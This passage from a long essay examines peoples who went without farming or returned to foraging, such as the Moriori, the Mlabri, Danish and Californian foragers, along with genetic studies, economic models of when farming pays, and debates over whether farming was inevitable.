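The Moriori did not die out either. Tommy Solomon, a farmer who died in 1933 and whom many people believed to be the last Moriori, left children and grandchildren, and other families also left descendants. Te Tari Whakatau counts 872 adults and 860 children registered with the Moriori trust. In the 2020 settlement, the Moriori received an apology, land and 18 million New Zealand dollars. According to the New Zealand Government's *Progressing shared redress between Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri* (2026), a bill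 that would give the Moriori and the invaders' descendants joint ownership of a lagoon bed passed its first reading in September 2026.

### The Mlabri

The Mlabri are a few hundred people in the mountains of northern Thailand and western Laos. Thai villagers called them "spirits of the yellow leaves" because they built shelters from banana leaves and moved on when the leaves turned yellow. They hunted and gathered, and bartered forest products for rice and scraps of cloth. Some researchers thought the Mlabri descended from the region's ancient foragers.

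Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005), in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, compared the DNA of the Mlabri with that of six farming peoples in northern Thailand. All 58 Mlabri tested had the same sequence in a 360-letter stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother. No other known human population lacked variation there. The 54 men tested had only four patterns at nine places on the Y chromosome where a short sequence repeats a variable number of times, and these formed two pairs of near-identical patterns. Nine similar markers on the other chromosomes also varied unusually little.

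A population this uniform probably descends from very few people. To estimate how few, the team drew mitochondrial types at random from the Akha, one of the farming peoples, to represent the founding women. Two founders had the same type in 24 percent of trials, but three did in less than 1 percent. Repeating this with the other five peoples never gave an upper limit above three women. The Y chromosome results were consistent with at most three to six founding men.

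The team then estimated the date from the rate at which mutations accumulate. The middle estimates were about 1235 CE from mitochondrial DNA and about 1515 CE from the Y chromosome. The margins of error are wide, and the mitochondrial range runs from before 2000 BCE to the eighteenth century CE.

Oota and colleagues inferred that the Mlabri's founders came from farmers because the Mlabri's DNA types also occur among farming peoples in the region, whereas long-established foragers such as the !Kung of southern Africa usually have types that their farming neighbours lack. The Mlabri language is also closest to Tin and Khmu, which farming villagers speak. The Tin Prai, a Tin-speaking group, have a story that their villagers once expelled two children and sent them downriver on a raft, and that the children survived in the forest and became the Mlabri.

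### Objections to the study

Waters (2005), in *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”*, objected that the study forced a choice between two extremes. Most highlanders in the region both farm and forage, so the Mlabri may be at one end of a range. They could have been skilled foragers who began trading with settled villagers around 600 years ago. Waters also pointed out that the six farming peoples lived hundreds of kilometres to the west and had no known contact with the Mlabri, and that the team had not sampled the Mlabri's neighbours.

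In *Authors' Reply* (2005), Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota answered that their data only suggested a return to foraging, and agreed that somebody should test the neighbouring peoples. In *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri* (2010), Xu, Kangwanpong and colleagues tested them using more than 50,000 markers and found that the Mlabri were most closely related to the Htin, who speak Tin. If the Mlabri descended from an ancient forager population, they should have branched off before the region's other peoples, but they did not. Xu and colleagues still thought they could not tell from their data whether the founders had farmed.

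Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, sequenced complete mitochondrial DNA from 18 Mlabri and a long stretch of the Y chromosome from ten. They found one maternal and two paternal lineages, and dated the group's founding to within the last 1,000 years. The paternal lineages were closest to those of the Htin and Khmu. The Maniq, foragers in southern Thailand, were quite different, with much older lineages that they share with foragers in Malaysia. The samples are small, but there were only about 130 Mlabri in Thailand.

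Later work has therefore answered the objection about neighbours, and a recent split from a farming people is now well supported. Waters's other objection still has some force, because the founders may have come from a family that already lived mostly off the forest and so gave up little. Even so, their descendants foraged for centuries among closely related farmers.

### What going back required

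The two reversals had different causes, but both began with very few people, a few canoe crews on empty islands in one case and a single family in a forest in the other. These groups were far too small to be caught in Lenton and Scheffer's population trap. The much larger farming populations they left kept farming, so neither case counts against the worldwide adoption of farming.

The Moriori's crops failed, and the sea provided enough food to replace them. Crops grew well where the Mlabri lived, as their neighbours' farming shows. Oota and colleagues suggest that the group that founded the Mlabri may have been too small to farm. The Mlabri also needed a place where stronger neighbours would leave them alone, and the high forest mostly provided one, though Waters thinks that villagers probably captured or married some Mlabri women and took some children. Apart from the story of the raft,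 there is no good evidence that anyone drove the founders there. The forest protected them only as long as farmers and loggers had little use for it. In the late twentieth century much of it disappeared, and many Mlabri went to work in other people's fields.

Clear cases of a return to foraging are rare. Some anthropologists have proposed the same history for the Punan of Borneo and for the Guajá and Sirionó of lowland South America, but others think these peoples may descend from foragers who never farmed.

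### Food and weapons

The Moriori lived without crops or war, but only giving up war was a choice, because the climate ruled out crops. That choice proved fatal. The invaders went to the Chathams partly because they had heard that the people there would not fight. Growing crops would not have protected the Moriori, since the invaders were farmers who had themselves retreated from better-armed farmers.

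Fighting might not have saved them either. Their best chance came in November 1835, when only 470 invaders had landed, most of them sick, but the Moriori then saw them as guests. By the time of the council they faced about 900 people with guns and long experience of war, and more could have followed on the next ship. The law made defeat certain, when otherwise it might only have been likely. Nor does it explain the deaths under slavery, which Britain had the power to end from 1842.

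Nunuku's law worked while everyone who could reach the islands obeyed it, but European ships brought people who did not. Unlike the Californians, the Moriori had some warning, because 44 years before the invasion they had seen what guns could do. They responded by trying harder to be peaceful, which worked tolerably well with sealers and whalers but not with people who wanted their land. Their descendants do not regard the decision of 1836 as a mistake. In the deed they write that they do not consider themselves a "conquered people", because their ancestors kept the covenant.

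## What made refusal last

Some peoples went without farming, or without a large part of it, for about four centuries, and others for more than three thousand years. The comparison below covers nine cases.

| Case | Knew of farming? | Could have farmed? | How long | What kept neighbours away | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Yes, by about 4700 BCE | Yes | About 1,500 years after farmers settled 250 km away | Perhaps a dense, armed coastal population | Farmers moved in around 3950 BCE |
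| Northern Baltic coast | Yes | On a small scale | About 1,000 years, with a little barley | Shores and islands of little use to farmers; few farmers | Unknown |
| Rhine–Meuse delta | Yes | Little at first, more after 4000 BCE | About 1,250 years before the first fields, then as long again of part-farming | Marsh that farmers did not want | Local people farmed more from about 3000 BCE; migrants largely replaced them after 2500 BCE |
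| Eastern Maghreb | Yes, at least of herding | Herds yes, crops unclear | More than 1,000 years of herding without crops | Perhaps few incoming farmers | Unclear |
| Mainland Britain | Yes, from their ancestors | Yes | About 1,800 years with few cereals | Sea, and sparse populations beyond it | Migrants came from 2450 BCE; large-scale cereal growing returned around 1500 BCE |
| California | Yes, in the south | Mostly not without irrigation | About 3,700 years after maize reached the Southwest | Dry summers that ruled out maize | Spanish and American conquest |
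| Cape York | Yes | Probably, on a small scale | At least 1,200 years | Few gardeners, with no need of the land | British colonisation |
| Chatham Islands | Yes, from their ancestors | No, until potatoes arrived | About 400 years | 767 km of ocean | Invasion in 1835 |
| Northern Thailand (Mlabri) | Yes | Yes | Several centuries | High forest | Loggers and farmers cleared the forest |

Distance across water explains less about how long refusal lasted than one might expect. The Moriori were separated from farmers by the widest stretch of water and kept their way of life for about 400 years, while Denmark's foragers lasted more than three times as long with farmers on the same landmass. Outsiders ended at least five of the nine refusals. Only in the Rhine–Meuse delta is there good evidence that people moved to heavier farming themselves.

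### Rich food and unwanted land

Rich wild food gave foragers little reason to plant, but it did not keep farmers away from good soil. Denmark's foragers had both, and farmers eventually took their land. The Baltic sealers and most Californians lived where their neighbours' crops did badly, so farmers had little reason to come and mostly left them alone.

Anthropologists call the general version of the point about poor land the marginal habitat hypothesis, which holds that foraging survived mainly where farming would not work. If that were true everywhere, hardly any foragers would have refused farming, because hardly any could have farmed. Researchers have tested the hypothesis by comparing the land of recent foragers with that of recent farmers. They usually measure net primary productivity, the plant matter an area produces each year beyond what the plants use to keep themselves alive.

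Porter and Marlowe (2007) compared 186 societies from around the world, counting as foragers those that got less than 10 percent of their food from crops or livestock. They found that the foragers' land was not significantly less productive than the farmers'. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion using several measures of productivity.

In *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, that foragers lived on significantly less productive land. They studied the 1,188 societies for which the anthropologist George Murdock's database, the *Ethnographic Atlas*, records how intensively people farmed. The difference remained when they repeated the test on the smaller worldwide sample, and when they allowed for societies that share a language family or a continent.

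The teams may disagree partly because they defined foragers differently. The *Atlas* records dependence on farming in bands, one of which runs from 6 to 15 percent, so Medupe and colleagues could not use a 10 percent limit and instead counted everyone below 16 percent as a forager. Climate may also matter, because the two earlier teams had controls that left out foragers from cold climates, where little grows, and Medupe and colleagues describe no such step.

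Plant growth is a poor measure of available food, as both Cunningham's team and Medupe's accept. A rainforest produces an enormous amount of it, but most is wood and leaves or hangs too high to reach. Many small-scale gardeners live in such forests, which probably raises average plant growth for farmers as a whole. When Medupe and colleagues compared foragers only with intensive farmers, who keep permanent fields in use with manure, crop rotation or irrigation, they could not tell the two groups' land apart.

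The difference between those two groups seems to have been access to water that did not depend on local rain. The Pokomo of Kenya farm intensively in a near-desert because they live along the Tana, the country's largest river, much as the Mohave grew maize beside the Colorado. Too much rain was also a problem, because it drowns seedlings and favours weeds, pests and disease. Intensive farming was rare in the wettest regions, and the four exceptions, including the Inca and the Sherpa, all farmed in highlands. Among African societies, the clearest obstacle was the tsetse fly, which infects cattle. The estimated effects of malaria and elephants were too uncertain to draw conclusions from. Boreholes, electric fences and pesticides have since opened much of this land to intensive farming, so whether land is marginal depends on the kind of farming and the period.

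None of these tests is strong evidence about 4000 BCE, because ethnographers recorded most of the societies in the last two centuries. Bowles and Choi (2019) point out in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that farmers had pushed many foragers off better land by then. Foragers on poor soil in 1900 may have stayed there because nobody could farm it, or they may have moved there after farmers drove them off better land.

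Bowles and Choi also list foragers who were still living on good farmland when Europeans arrived, in Australia, parts of California and the Western Cape of South Africa. For Australia, they mapped where four major crops would grow without irrigation, and found large areas of suitable land where foragers are thought to have been most numerous. The map overstates how much of this land foragers could have farmed, because one of the areas is the modern wheat belt and wheat had not yet reached Australia. The northern and eastern coasts are better evidence, because they suit the yams that Torres Strait islanders grew.

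Northeast Asia is a useful check on the European cases because its foragers lived far from Europe. Uchiyama, Gillam and colleagues (2020), in *Populations dynamics in Northern Eurasian forests*, call the uptake of farming there "reluctant". People in the Liao River basin of north-eastern China had domesticated millet by about 5750 BCE, but did not make it the basis of their economy until about 2250 BCE, some 3,500 years later. In Japan, people of the Jōmon culture grew soybeans and adzuki beans and probably domesticated barnyard millet, yet they lived mainly on wild food until rice paddies arrived from about 1050 BCE. Uchiyama and colleagues think foragers in these forests had no pressing need to farm because they had nuts, game, river fish and, near the coast, seafood. They describe this abundance but do not measure it, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

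Foraging lasted longer still on Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. Leipe, Sergusheva and colleagues (2017), in *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture (5th–10th century AD)*, dated barley grains from a nearby islet to about 440–890 CE. The people who used them kept some pigs and probably grew the barley themselves, but got 60 to 94 percent of their protein from the sea. That estimate comes from bone protein, which is a poor guide to how much grain they ate. Even so, the pattern is close to that of the Baltic sealers. Hokkaido's people went on living mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering well into recorded history.

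### When farming starts to pay

Wild food becomes harder to get as more people share it. Foragers get less for each extra hour once they have used up the best patches, while early farmers with plenty of spare land get about the same from each new plot. Lenton and Scheffer describe a critical population density at which some farming becomes worthwhile.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose foraging yields 1,500 kilocalories an hour on empty land, and each person added per 100 square kilometres lowers that by 10. Farming yields a steady 1,000. With n foragers per 100 square kilometres, an hour of foraging yields

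1,500 − 10n

which equals 1,000 when n is 50. Below 50 people, anyone who plants is wasting time. Above 50, the extra people do better in the fields. If the population reaches 80, then 50 of them forage, 30 farm, and everybody gets 1,000 kilocalories an hour. If it later falls to 40, they can all forage again and get 1,100. This is why the change is reversible at first.

The population at which people switch to farming depends on the place. On a rich coast where foraging starts at 2,500 kilocalories, it is 150 people instead of 50. Where the only available crop yields 700 kilocalories, because the summers are too dry or the nights too cold, it is 80. So a growing population need not end a refusal if the wild food increases too, as it did off Denmark.

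The numbers in the illustration are made up, but there is evidence for its assumption that foraging returns more than farming on empty land. Bowles and Bogaard (2023), in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?*, use estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen for wild grasses under conditions like those of the early Fertile Crescent. By these estimates, harvesting wild stands returned 1,088 kilocalories an hour, while cultivating the same grasses returned 677.

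A group that planned its work together would start farming sooner than individuals who each considered only what their own hour of work brought in, because every additional forager makes foraging slightly worse for all the others. In the illustration, n foragers together bring in 1,500n − 10n² for each hour they all work. The 26th adds only 990, less than the 1,000 that person could get by farming. A group trying to get the most food for its members would therefore start farming at about 25 people, half the density at which individuals would. The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed assume this kind of joint planning in their account of how farming began. Bowles and Bogaard doubt that groups of a hundred or more could have managed it if, as Dow and Reed also assume, everybody was purely self-interested.

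With the same numbers, population growth can trap a society in farming. If nobody can live on less than 500 kilocalories an hour, the 100 square kilometres can feed at most 100 foragers. A population of 150, most of them farmers, cannot return to foraging unless a third of them die or leave.

Population pressure is a poor explanation of how farming began. Bowles and Choi infer from the ages of people buried in cemeteries that the population of the Levant had been steady or shrinking for almost eight centuries before farming. Bowles and Bogaard add that the region's large settlements appeared only with regular cultivation, after about 8500 BCE. The threshold better explains why people who already knew of farming could ignore it. As long as a few dozen people shared a large area with good fishing, they had nothing to gain from growing barley as their neighbours did.

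### How soon farmers catch up

A farmer may have got less food than a forager for an hour's work, but far more from a given area. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of what a family of five needed in a year. Foragers thought to resemble those of the late Ice Age used about 6,000 hectares per family of five. Farming populations therefore had room to grow long after foragers had filled their land.

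A second illustration shows how much growth matters. Suppose foragers outnumber farmers by 100 to 1, and the farming population grows 0.9 percentage points a year faster. The farmers draw level after

ln(100) / 0.009 ≈ 510 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting with more foragers delays this surprisingly little. At 1,000 to 1 the farmers need about 770 years, so ten times as many foragers gain only 260 years. The difference in growth matters much more. Halve it and the farmers need about 1,020 years. Cut it to 0.1 points and they need about 4,600, and if the farmers are not growing faster at all they never catch up.

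Real populations do not grow at a steady rate for centuries, but the arithmetic helps explain the Baltic and Britain, where the growth that usually gave farmers their advantage had stopped or reversed. Native Californians were numerous, but their numbers might not have protected them for long beside a fast-growing farming population that could use their land.

### Sharing and property

Bowles and Choi ask why anybody began farming if it gave less food per hour of work, and why farming began independently only about a dozen times at most if foragers everywhere understood how plants grow. They argue that farming needed private property, which was rare among foragers.

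The duty to share food is an obstacle to farming. About fifty years ago two men of the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, tried growing rice after seeing it nearby. Other Batek simply harvested it, and the two men gave up because they felt obliged to share what they had with the whole group. Anthropologists have recorded similar demands on would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana and the Hiwi of Venezuela, and the same duty may have discouraged gardening on Cape York.

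One person cannot fix this, because claiming a field among people who do not recognise such claims leads to a quarrel and no harvest. Bowles and Choi model the problem as a game in which people meet in pairs and settle who gets what. Some follow a sharing rule and help to punish those who break it. Others follow a property rule, keeping what they hold and leaving others what they hold. When ownership is clear, a group in which everyone follows the property rule is stable, because nobody gains by breaking it. When ownership is often in dispute, the rule breaks down and people fight. Nobody can easily say who owns a herd of deer or a patch of wild roots, but a planted plot or a grain store has an obvious owner. Farming therefore makes property easier to maintain, which in turn makes farming worth the work.

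Sharing and property are rules that can each last indefinitely once most people follow them. A group moves from sharing to property only if enough people break with custom at about the same time to make the new rule worth following. Suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of breaking with custom in a given year, and 40 percent of the group must do so together. The chance of a switch is about 1.3 percent a year in a group of ten and less than one in a trillion in a group of a hundred. Bowles and Choi acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that people in larger villages must have talked it over and changed together.

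Bowles and Choi think settled foragers were the most likely to adopt private property, because a warmer and steadier climate after about 9700 BCE let more people stay in one place, where they acquired houses and stores worth owning. Some of these groups then took up farming, but others had property and did not farm. Bowles and Choi give California and the Baltic coast as examples. Property alone was therefore not enough to make people farm when wild food was good.

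The model is less convincing for northern Australia. Bowles and Choi think Australians did not farm because they lacked private property, but people on Cape York did have private rights in land. It is unclear whether they could have kept a crop to themselves. The model also treats each group in isolation. Foragers with farming neighbours could see private property working, or marry into a farming community, as people in the Rhine–Meuse delta may have done.

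Bowles and Choi also cite data on 870 small-scale societies, mostly from the mid-twentieth century. About 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming, and another 23 percent got at least 85 percent. Only 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent. Societies do seem to cluster at the two ends, as one would expect if each way of life needs its own rules. But more than half fell between 15 and 85 percent, so mixed economies were common.

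### Foragers and farmers as competitors

Sharing rules might keep a group from farming, but they do not keep farmers out. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, whose estimates for Denmark put the end of foraging centuries after the first farmers came, built their model around that second problem. With H for the number of foragers and F for the number of farmers, their two equations are

dH/dt = r_H H (1 − H/K_H) − d_H H F

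dF/dt = r_F F (1 − F/K_F) + a d_H H F − d_F H F

The left-hand side of each equation is the yearly change in that population. The r terms are growth rates, and for farmers r also includes migrants arriving from elsewhere. K is the largest population the land can support in each way of life. The d terms are the losses that each group causes the other, and a is the share of lost foragers who became farmers. A loss could be a killing, a death from disease, or a family that left the region because farmers had cleared its hunting grounds.

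The Max Planck Society's *Modelling the demography of agricultural transitions* describes the farmers as "predators" and the foragers as "prey". The comparison is loose, because predators starve without prey, but the farmers' numbers can grow without any foragers.

Once farmers have filled the land, a few remaining foragers recover if their yearly growth rate, r_H, is larger than their yearly loss rate, d_H K_F. Otherwise they die out. In the team's trial runs with d_H at 0.01, foragers had to grow by more than 1.5 percent a year to recover. When the team fitted the equations to radiocarbon dates, the middle estimate of forager growth was below 1 percent a year in all three regions they studied.

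The equations also allow foragers to keep farmers out if the first settlers lose more people to the foragers than they gain through births, migration and converts. In trial runs where farmers grew by 2 percent a year, only foragers survived when d_F was above about 0.02 and d_H was below about 0.01. A defended coast like the one Denmark may have had would match this outcome. But the team did not fit this outcome to real places, so the fitted model describes how refusals ended but doesn't explain how Denmark's lasted so long.

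The endings took very different lengths of time. Measured from a century before the earliest dated farming:

| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers | Foragers disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Spain | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

These figures are averages over many runs of the model, which starts with about one farmer to seven foragers in all three regions. Under the simple growth formula, the Danish figure implies that farmers gained on foragers by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and the Spanish figure implies about 1.2. Kyushu is an island, but its farmers came by sea from Korea, so the water gave its foragers little protection once people wanted to cross it.

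Genetic studies give a gentler picture of some other places. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people along farming's inland route across Europe. It estimates that the farmers' breeding population was about five times that of the foragers, but that competition between the two was limited and mixing increased locally over time. *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* had to leave competition out of its simulations for central Europe, because when it was included the simulated foragers vanished long before the real ones, some of whom were still there around 2400 BCE. The lack of competition was therefore an assumption rather than a result, but the mismatch does indicate that simple competition predicts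 foragers disappearing too early.

Both kinds of study may be right about their own regions. Competition would be weak where farmers kept to fertile soils and foragers to marsh, forest or shore, and much stronger where both wanted the same land, as they eventually did in Denmark.

Foragers in Ethiopia have had farming neighbours into the present, but this did not determine what happened to them. *Structure and ancestry patterns of Ethiopians in genome-wide autosomal DNA* reports a strong recent decline in the effective population size of the Chabu, a small and marginalised group in the highland forests. Effective population size is an estimate from DNA of how many people contributed children to later generations. It can fall because a group has become isolated and marries within itself, even if the number of people alive has changed less. Other Ethiopian foragers followed different paths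 as farming spread around them, and not all of their populations shrank.

### Choice and luck

Foragers controlled some of the conditions that let them go without farming. Californians managed their oaks and the Owens Valley Paiute irrigated wild plants, which let more people live without crops. The Baltic sealers settled small islands that farmers did not want. The delta people kept their plots small, which left them free to move when a river changed course. People also upheld sharing rules, although probably for reasons unrelated to farming.

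The conditions that mattered most were largely a matter of luck. Denmark's foragers had a productive sea, California had too little summer rain for maize, and the people of Gotland benefited from a decline of farming in northern Europe that they did not cause. In nearly every case, the most important condition was that farmers either did not want the land or were too few to take it. Foragers could seldom do much about either, though Denmark is the most likely exception, if its people did defend their coast.

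There is also no evidence that farmers made a lasting agreement to stay off foragers' land, although an agreement in 4500 BCE would have left no trace. The Moriori's offer of peace did not stop their invaders. Foragers could choose how to live, but how long they could continue depended largely on their neighbours' numbers and needs.

### The refusals nobody can see

The list of nine cases is biased toward long refusals, because archaeologists notice them far more easily than short ones. Radiocarbon dates are seldom precise enough to distinguish a people who refused farming for fifty years and then lost their land from one that farmers replaced at once.

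The bias can be large. Suppose, as another invented example, that 100 foraging peoples refused farming, 90 for 50 years and ten for 1,000 years, an average of 145 years. Archaeologists who could detect only refusals longer than 300 years would find the ten long ones and conclude that refusals typically lasted 1,000 years.

Some missing cases would count the other way. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think that farmers may have tried and failed to settle parts of eastern Spain, and that nobody has found the remains. If foragers drove some of them off, those successful refusals are missing from the record. Their model also leaves out people who went from farming back to foraging, because the team was interested in the average course of events and archaeological dates are seldom precise enough to show a local return.

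Long refusals occurred in places with rich coasts and unwanted land, but this doesn't show that these conditions made refusal last, because foragers who lost quickly may have had rich coasts too. Checking would require a list of all the foragers in a region who met farmers, chosen without regard to what happened next, with a record of their food, numbers and soil. The three regions in the 2025 model are a small step in that direction, but the team picked them because farming there came mainly with migrants.

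The nine cases are therefore good evidence that people could refuse farming for a very long time, since one well-documented refusal is enough to establish that, but we can't infer much from them about how often refusal worked. Incoming farmers largely replaced the foragers across most of Europe, so foragers who met farmers there in 5500 BCE were unlikely to hold out for a thousand years, as those in Denmark did.

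## Was farming inevitable in the long run?

Around 10,000 BCE everyone was a forager. By 1500 CE only about 1 percent of people were, according to an estimate in Svizzero and Tisdell's *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* (2015), and by 2000 CE the share was 0.001 percent. Individual peoples refused farming for a very long time, but the world as a whole adopted it.

### Ten separate beginnings

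The best reason to think farming was bound to appear is that people started it many times. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, count about ten independent origins. (The Pleistocene is the epoch of ice ages before the Holocene.) Each centre began with local plants, and as far as archaeologists can tell, none had farming neighbours when it began. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflower, marsh elder, goosefoot and a native squash by about 4000 BCE. Maize from Mexico reached them some 4,000 years later and remained a minor crop for another 900 years.

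The Americas come close to a rerun of history, because people there developed farming without any contact with the farmers of Asia. In the 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that inventions tend to arrive in a similar order everywhere, once the ones they depend on exist, and that people mostly settle the details. Farming fits this theory better than most inventions do. Writing, for example, was invented independently only three or four times, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk about a database of more than 1,550 technologies. But having the prerequisites for an invention does not guarantee that it will follow.

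### Why nobody farmed in the Ice Age

Modern humans lived through at least 30,000 years of the last Ice Age without farming, and then several groups took it up within a few thousand years of one another. Richerson and colleagues explain both facts by the climate. Greenland ice, which in places shows changes over about ten years, indicates that Ice Age temperatures swung sharply within centuries and even decades. Sediment off Santa Barbara, California, shows that sea temperatures there swung by about 8 °C, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene, the period since the Ice Age. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. People who had spent generations adapting to a few plants could not have switched, as foragers could, to whatever grew well that year. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million against 250 at the start of the Holocene,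 which slowed plant growth.

A cold spell from about 10,950 to 9650 BCE helps to separate these two causes. Carbon dioxide kept rising during it, but the weather became erratic again. The Natufian foragers of the Levant, who had settled in villages and lived partly on wild cereals, went back to moving around, which suggests that unstable weather was an obstacle in itself. Some archaeologists think the cold spell instead pushed the Natufians into their first attempts at cultivation, and the radiocarbon dates for the critical centuries are too imprecise to settle the question.

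An older explanation for the timing was that the world's population grew slowly until people had no choice but to farm. Richerson and colleagues show that this would not have taken nearly long enough. If a population grows quickly when food is plentiful and slows as the land fills, the time it needs is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))]

Here r is the yearly growth rate with plenty of food, p₀ is the starting population as a fraction of the most the land can feed, and p is the same fraction at the end. If r is 1 percent, a population would grow from 1 percent of the limit to 99 percent in about 920 years. At the same r, ten thousand people could fill the Old World at one person per square kilometre in about 1,400 years. Even if r were a tenth as large, growing from 1 percent of the limit to 99 percent would take about 9,200 years, far less than the time modern humans spent in the Ice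 Age. Food shortages must therefore have been common long before anyone farmed.

*The Ant and the Grasshopper* disputes the view that steadier weather led to farming. It attributes farming to stronger seasons, which led people to settle and store food. The climate explanation also has to explain why nobody farmed during an earlier warm period, which began about 128,000 BCE. Richerson and colleagues suggest that people then did not yet behave as modern humans do. That is plausible, but it would mean that people who behave as we do have lived through only one long period of stable climate. Farming arose many times in that period, but nobody knows what people would have done in another.

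### The competitive ratchet

Richerson and colleagues argue that once farming was possible, it was compulsory in the long run because of what they call a competitive ratchet. A group that gets more food from a piece of land can support more people there, and will sooner or later be able to push out a group that gets less. This is compatible with Bowles's finding that early farmers got less food per hour of work than foragers, since the ratchet depends on the yield of the land. Farmers also hunted, and even without attacking their neighbours they could deplete the game and the best wild plants those neighbours relied on.

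Svizzero and Tisdell report that foragers still occupied a third of the world in 1500 CE. If they made up 1 percent of the population, the rest of the land was about fifty times as densely populated as theirs. Some of that gap existed because the foragers' third included a great deal of desert and tundra.

Weapons may have spread under similar pressure. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies were present in 373 societies, from 35 parts of the world, over almost 10,000 years. World population, closeness to the trade routes across Eurasia, and the spread of iron and horse riding all predicted how advanced a region's weapons were. The size and organisation of individual states hardly mattered. They explain this pattern by arguing that a weapon that had proved itself put "existential pressure" on neighbouring societies to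 adopt it, though they did not measure that pressure directly. The results fit the view that over thousands of years the decisions of any one society count for little, but they cannot show how much choice each society had at the time.

### What stayed open

Societies moved toward farming at very different speeds. Japan's Jōmon people were living in settled villages by about 9000 BCE, some 8,000 years before rice farming arrived. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 8000 BCE but did not live mainly by farming until thousands of years later. Around 950 CE farming spread briefly into the southern and eastern Great Basin, the dry country around Utah, before foraging replaced it. Richerson and colleagues think such reversals were rare. They also note that irrigation methods from the Southwest later worked in California with modest changes, so California's dry summers may have been less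 of a barrier to maize than they seem.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews research on innovation in general and finds a lot of room for chance. There are far more ways to combine existing technologies than anyone could try, inventors search them haphazardly, and whichever technology gets an early lead attracts most of the later improvement. But the useful combinations may be few, and inventors can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that people can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a great deal, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually.

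Farming fits this well. It arrived thousands of years apart in different regions, people took up its parts in different orders, and wheat, rice and maize all supported large populations. But Clancy is asking about societies where improvement is already the rule, and adds that this is "hardly a given". Improvement may not have been the rule for foragers whose way of life was working.

Some determinists would say that this variety doesn't matter, because foraging never led to an industrial economy. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, replies in *No True Scotland* that the great majority of farming states never industrialised either. Historians also disagree about whether coal, printing, population or something else made industry possible, so nobody can confidently say which earlier technologies led to it. Maas considers other tests of which societies count as properly technological,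 such as monuments, survival and moral progress, and finds none of them defensible. Maas therefore wants to admit premodern cases as evidence first and weigh them afterwards. Slow-changing societies may even be better evidence in one respect, because the effects of one technology have time to appear before the next arrives.

Denmark and California should not be dismissed because the people there were foragers, since throwing out every society that took a different path would make convergence true by definition. But a long list of such cases doesn't show that they were common, because anyone who collects surprising departures from the usual path will end up with one either way. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and says that many still need checking. Maas also allows that foragers living on fish and shellfish may never have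 had a large enough population for an industrial revolution. Divergent cases are therefore better evidence of what one society could do than of where the world was heading.

### Persuasion, growth and conquest

Farming could spread because foragers were persuaded of its merits, because farmers had more children, or because farmers took foragers' land. Foragers choose farming only in the first case. Richerson and colleagues describe farmers offering foragers a price for their land, an attractive idea, or "a dismal choice" between flight, submission and fighting against the odds. A map of farming's spread would look much the same in all three cases.

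Population growth probably accounts for most of the fall in the foragers' share. The world had perhaps 450 or 500 million people in 1500 CE, so the 1 percent who were foragers numbered about five million. Estimates of the whole population before farming are rough, but most lie between a few million and ten million. The number of foragers may therefore have fallen by half, or hardly at all, while their share fell from 100 percent to 1. Even if ten million foragers had kept all their land and never farmed, they would have been only about 2 percent of humanity by 1500. Farmers still replaced most of the foragers in Europe, while foragers in places such as California became more numerous.

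Among the nine cases, the Rhine–Meuse delta is the best example of persuasion, while California, Cape York and the Chatham Islands are examples of conquest. Denmark is harder to classify because the incoming farmers may have displaced the foragers by violence or by outnumbering them.

Svizzero has proposed that trade led foragers in Denmark to take up farming. In this account, they exchanged raw materials for farmers' food, and the materials slowly lost value against food until people who had entered the trade willingly could no longer live by foraging. Such trade may have trapped foragers elsewhere, but genomes from Denmark are evidence against Svizzero's proposal. If large numbers of foragers had turned to farming, they should have left more descendants among the later farmers.

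Even people who are persuaded to adopt a technology do not always choose it freely. Under Dafoe's mechanism, they may adopt it because they expect to lose their land without it. An archaeologist could not tell from cattle bones and barley whether people had wanted to farm or had farmed out of this fear.

### One people, one region, the whole world

Dafoe observes that researchers find choice when they study a case closely and pattern when they study a long period. This helps to separate the three propositions in the claim that nobody can refuse a powerful technology. One is universal adoption, the idea that every society able to use a technology ends up using it. Denmark is enough to show that this is false for farming, and whole regions, such as much of north-eastern Asia and nearly all of Australia, went without farming for longer than Denmark did. Most of these refusals have since ended,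 but a people has not adopted farming if someone else seized its land and ploughed it.

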